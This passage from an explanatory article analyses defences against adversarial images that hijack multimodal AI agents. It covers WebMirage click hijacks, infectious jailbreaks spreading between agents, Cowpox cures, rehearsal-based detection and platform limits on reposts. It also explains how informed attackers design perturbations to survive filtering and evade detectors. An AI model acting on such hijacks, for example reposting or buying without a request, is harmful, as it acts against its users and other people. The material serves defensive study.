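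These tests used chat models, and the direction came from jailbreaks. An order to repost a photo of a singer contains nothing harmful for a model to refuse, so it may not produce activations in that direction. Developers could look for a direction for hijacks, but the jailbreak results don't show that one exists.

### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence can look much better than it is if the attacker in the test doesn't know about it. Let *T* be the processing that the defence applies to a picture. An uninformed attacker minimises *L*(*x* + *δ*, *q*; *y*), and the defence then disturbs the result. An informed attacker minimises *L*(*T*(*x* + *δ*), *q*; *y*) and so optimises the picture to work after processing. Only a test with an informed attacker shows how much protection remains once the defence is public.

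In the Facebook uploads described earlier, re-encoding stopped more than half of the ordinary perturbations but only a few of those designed to survive it. Attackers can also design images to evade detection. Aichberger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial images. The WebMirage images were apparently calculated for unfiltered pages, so an attacker who knew about the filtering might do better than the results in the table.

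Han and colleagues use "adaptive" for the reverse case, a defence designed with a particular attack in mind. WebMirage makes the model write the label of the attacker's item, so they replaced simple labels such as "A" with random six-character codes that changed at every step. There are 16⁶, or about 17 million, possible codes, and the attacker can't know which one the item will receive.

On 630 retail tasks, this reduced the attack's average success from 93.8% to 11.7%. But the agents' share of correct choices without an attack fell from 100% to 15.9%, because the models were bad at using the codes. With LLaVA-1.5, the attack succeeded in 11.8% of cases, while the agent chose correctly in 10.8% of ordinary tasks. Most of the apparent protection probably came from the agents' failure to write any useful label. Han and colleagues suggest training models to use random codes, but an agent that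 learns to copy the code beside the right item might also learn to copy the code beside the attacker's item.

### Blocking the share instead of finding the perturbation

To detect an altered picture, software has to distinguish tiny calculated changes from the grain and compression in ordinary photographs. A share is much easier to recognise, because a social network offers only a few ways to publish something, and each involves a specific button or browser request. Software can block that request without knowing why the model made it, so the same rule would work against a perturbation, faint text or a visible pop-up.

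It would also interfere little with normal use, since most people who ask for a summary of their feed don't want the agent to repost anything. In the formula for a feed, it lowers *c*, the chance that a hijacked agent completes the share. In the earlier example, where 40 agents see each share and *R* is 2, blocking 90% of unrequested shares would cut *R* to 0.2.

This is compatible with the WebMirage results, in which WebGuard, the tool that assesses the risk of each action, didn't reduce the attack's success at all. There, the user had asked the agent to buy something, and the hijacked click also led to a purchase, but of the wrong item. An unrequested repost is a different kind of action from the one the user asked for, so a checker doesn't have to judge which of two similar items is right.

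The other two tools looked for signs that WebMirage doesn't have to leave. WebSentinel searches a page's text for injected instructions, but WebMirage adds no text. Consistency Check compares independent descriptions of the pictures with the agent's interpretation. WebMirage can change the agent's choice without changing how the agent describes a picture.

*MIP against Agent* proposes a checker that receives only the user's request and the agent's next actions. Because the checker never sees the screenshot, the perturbation can't act on it directly. The Oxford attack made the model write a program unrelated to the user's task, which such a checker should easily reject. The paper also suggests comparing each action with the current context of the task. This could catch subtler deviations, but it is less secure if the context includes notes written by a model that the image has already hijacked.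 The paper doesn't test either proposal.

A checker of this kind must identify what an action will do. A command such as "click element 21" or "click at 420, 310" doesn't show that the agent is about to repost something. The software could look up the button's name in the page's code, which the platform writes and someone posting a picture normally can't change. If the checker identified the button from the screenshot instead, the perturbation could affect the checker too.

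An agent that manages a company's social media account is harder to protect, because its user wants it to share posts. The checker would have to judge whether each picture fits the request, and an altered photo looks as suitable as the original.

#### Asking the user

Software can also ask the user before it publishes anything. If it asks only about actions that other people will see, most tasks will run without interruption. With the same *R* of 2, this would stop the spread only if users rejected more than half of the unrequested shares. Someone who has approved many harmless requests may approve one more without reading it, and nothing in the picture looks suspicious. Users can also turn off the approval requests, as in the Gemini CLI demonstration.

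#### Separating the plan from the page

A stricter design keeps strangers' posts from affecting which actions the agent takes. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan, such as opening the feed, collecting ten posts and summarising them. A second model reads the posts but can return only information. If an altered picture hijacks the second model, the summary may be wrong, but the plan contains no sharing step for the software to carry out.

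This works best when the agent can get information through fixed commands. An agent that operates a screen has to look at it to decide where to click. If the plan says to open the next page, the second model has to find the button, and an altered picture could make it return the position of the share button instead. Ran and Zhao redirected clicks in a similar way, although they could change the whole screenshot. The design would also need to check which button the agent is about to press.

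None of the studies discussed here tested this separation or user confirmation on agents that read the screen. The argument for both defences is strong, but we can't tell from it how many ordinary tasks they would disrupt.

Limiting what the agent can reach is simpler. Until developers fix these weaknesses, Aichberger and colleagues recommend that people avoid such agents or run them in a virtual machine (an isolated simulated computer) that holds no sensitive data. This protects files and passwords, but it doesn't stop a repost if the agent is logged in to the user's social media account. An agent that reads public posts without logging in can't repost them, but it can't see the user's personal feed either.

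### A cure that spreads between agents

An outbreak can end even if some agents remain vulnerable. In the *Agent Smith* model, the image dies out if *β*, the chance that a carrier passes it on, is at most 2*γ*, where *γ* is the rate at which carriers lose it. A defence can therefore work by lowering *β* or raising *γ*.

Cowpox, the defence by Wu and colleagues, does this with a second picture. It runs on only a few agents, which helps when a defender can't change the others. When a defended agent receives a picture, a language model inspects the answer the picture produced. If the answer looks harmful, the agent creates a "cure", a picture that the retrieval program ranks above the attacker's but leads to normal conversation. Infected agents then select the cure and pass it on. The researchers made cures either by altering the attacker's picture further or by starting from a harmless one.

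The inspector's accuracy was mediocre. With one check per answer, it missed harmful content in 12.5% of all cases tested and raised false alarms in 2.8%. With three checks, misses fell to 3.0%, but false alarms rose to 7.9%. Cowpox can still work despite misses because a spreading image usually reaches the defended agents again.

The main tests had 128 agents, four of them defended. With a perturbation budget of 8 steps and cures made from the attacker's picture, the infection curves were:

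| Measure | No defence | Cowpox |
|---|---|---|
| Infected in round 16 | 34.4% | 21.9% |
| Infected in round 32 | 81.3% | 50.8% |
| Infected in round 50 | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| Highest share in any round | 99.2% | 55.5% |
| Infected at least once by round 16 | 36.7% | 24.2% |
| Infected at least once by round 24 | 86.7% | 76.6% |
| Infected at least once by round 32 | 93.8% | 83.6% |

Cowpox therefore ended the outbreak but prevented few infections. In every setting tested, 84% to 92% of agents had been infected at least once by round 32. Recovery doesn't undo the harm if a single infection is enough to leak a password.

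The delay occurs because so few agents are defended. If the attacker's picture spreads at random, there is a 31% chance that none of the four defended agents has received it by the time a quarter of the population carries it. The cure then starts from one agent, after the attacker's picture has already reached many. With 16 defended agents, the peak fell to about 40%.

The cure lowers *β* because the retrieval program stops selecting the attacker's picture. It also effectively raises *γ*, since infected agents return to normal even if the old picture is still in their albums. In Wu and colleagues' derivation, the infected share eventually falls to zero if a cured agent is more likely to convert an infected partner than an infected agent is to convert a cured one. The derivation assumes that agents have very long text memories and don't recover by themselves.

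The researchers also tested an attacker who obtained the cure and used it to develop a new attack. When they released the new attack picture in round 65, it caused a second outbreak with a much lower peak. They argue that defenders have a lasting advantage because a cure only has to be the picture that the retrieval program prefers, while an attack also has to make the model write a particular text. This is true of the best possible pictures, but in practice both sides find only approximate solutions, and a new attack can infect many agents before a cure for it arrives.

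### Agents that rehearse their next conversations

*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) criticises Cowpox for replacing one dominant picture with another, which keeps agents talking about the same things. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem themselves. The newer study's foresight-guided defence instead tries to find and delete the attacker's picture before an agent can send it.

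Each agent rehearses conversations between invented characters, using pictures from its own album. In a healthy agent, different characters usually choose different pictures and say different things. In an infected agent, they tend to choose the same picture and produce similar text. The defence measures the variety of pictures by their entropy:

*E* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the share of rehearsals that select a given picture. The standard setup has four characters in two pairs. In one rehearsed round, *E* is zero if both pairs choose the same picture and positive otherwise. Two healthy pairs choosing at random from ten pictures would agree 10% of the time, which roughly fits the 12.3% false-alarm rate that the researchers found when they used this measure alone. When they also required the conversations to be similar, the rate fell to 6.8%.

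If an agent's rehearsals have changed abruptly since the last check, the defence treats the infection as new and deletes the latest picture. Otherwise, it repeatedly halves the album and checks each part until it has narrowed down where the attacker's picture is.

In tests of 64 rounds, at most seven of the 128 agents (5.47%) were ever infected. In most settings, none were, because the defence removed all four initial copies before the first conversation. With a budget of 16 steps, the defence also prevented every infection on InternVL2, InstructBLIP and Qwen2-VL.

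This defence mainly raises *γ*. In separate tests, it detected 88% to 100% of infected agents. Even if it detected only 88% and carriers passed the picture on at every opportunity, *R* would be about 1/(2 × 0.88), or 0.57. According to the paper, 70% of the 800 agents in these tests were infected, but its precision and accuracy figures are consistent with a share of 30%. The detection and false-alarm rates don't depend on that share.

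This defence takes more computation than Cowpox because every agent has to run the check. It doubles the running time with four characters and quadruples it with eight. If healthy agents trigger false alarms 6.5% of the time and the check runs in every round, each healthy agent would trigger about four false alarms in 64 rounds. In a test of the cleaning step, the defence removed 97.7% of the attackers' pictures but kept only 80.6% of the harmless ones.

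The study also compared how varied the agents' choices of pictures remained. On LLaVA, the foresight-guided defence kept all the variety found in a population without an attack, while Cowpox kept 42% by the last round. On InternVL2, the foresight-guided defence kept 54% and Cowpox 18%, so the newer defence doesn't always preserve normal behaviour.

Cowpox's results in these tests depended strongly on the model. With Cowpox in place, the highest infection rate in any round was 40.6% on LLaVA, lower than the roughly 70% that Wu and colleagues reported with the same perturbation budget. On Qwen2-VL, the highest rate was 82.8%, and every agent was infected at some point.

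The attacks in this comparison follow *Agent Smith*, which predates both defences. The near-zero infection rates therefore show how well the foresight-guided check handles a known attack. A picture designed to get past the check would be a harder test.

Neither defence could be applied directly to a social media feed. Agents there don't have to share anything, so a cure would spread only if it, too, made them post things that their users hadn't requested. The rehearsal idea seems easier to adapt. An agent's software could run the model on the same screen with several unrelated requests and stop if the model proposed sharing the same post each time. Each step would then take several times as much computation, and the simulations don't show how well this would work.

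### What the platform can do

Social media platforms can act without waiting for every developer to fix its agents. The studies discussed here tested only one of the platforms' options, re-encoding images. The case for the others rests on argument and experience with older worms.

Limiting how often each account can share would stop one hijacked agent from flooding the network, but it would do little against a worm that needs only one share from each account. Limiting how fast a single picture can spread through automated accounts would be more useful. If *R* is 2 and each generation takes an hour, new shares reach about a thousand in ten hours. If the platform holds every automated repost for five hours, reaching that number takes 60 hours. The delay doesn't reduce *R*, but it gives the platform more time to find and remove the picture.

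If agents upload their own copies of the picture, the platform has to find each one. An exact fingerprint matches only identical files, so it can miss a copy that has been re-encoded. A perceptual fingerprint also matches pictures that look alike, but the altered photo looks almost the same as the harmless original, so it could match both. Removing every match for the Taylor Swift picture in Gal's example could therefore delete thousands of harmless posts. The platform could avoid this by replacing all the matches with a clean version of the photo.

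Labels for accounts run by agents would help a platform apply such limits. Labelling requires agents to identify themselves or the platform to recognise them, which is difficult when an agent uses a person's ordinary browser and account. With labels, the platform could hide agents' reposts from other agents, but this might not be enough.

In the earlier example with both agents and people, each share led to 0.2 new shares by agents and 0.9 by people. If agents no longer saw one another's reposts, the agent-to-agent number would fall from 0.2 to zero, but the image would keep spreading. People would still see agents' reposts and share the image, and other agents would see it from them. The product of the agent-to-person and person-to-agent numbers is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, which exceeds the threshold of (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.9), or 0.1. If the platform instead hid agents' reposts from everyone until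 the account's owner approved them, and owners approved none, the image would die out, because only people's shares would continue the spread and each would lead to 0.9 new shares by people.
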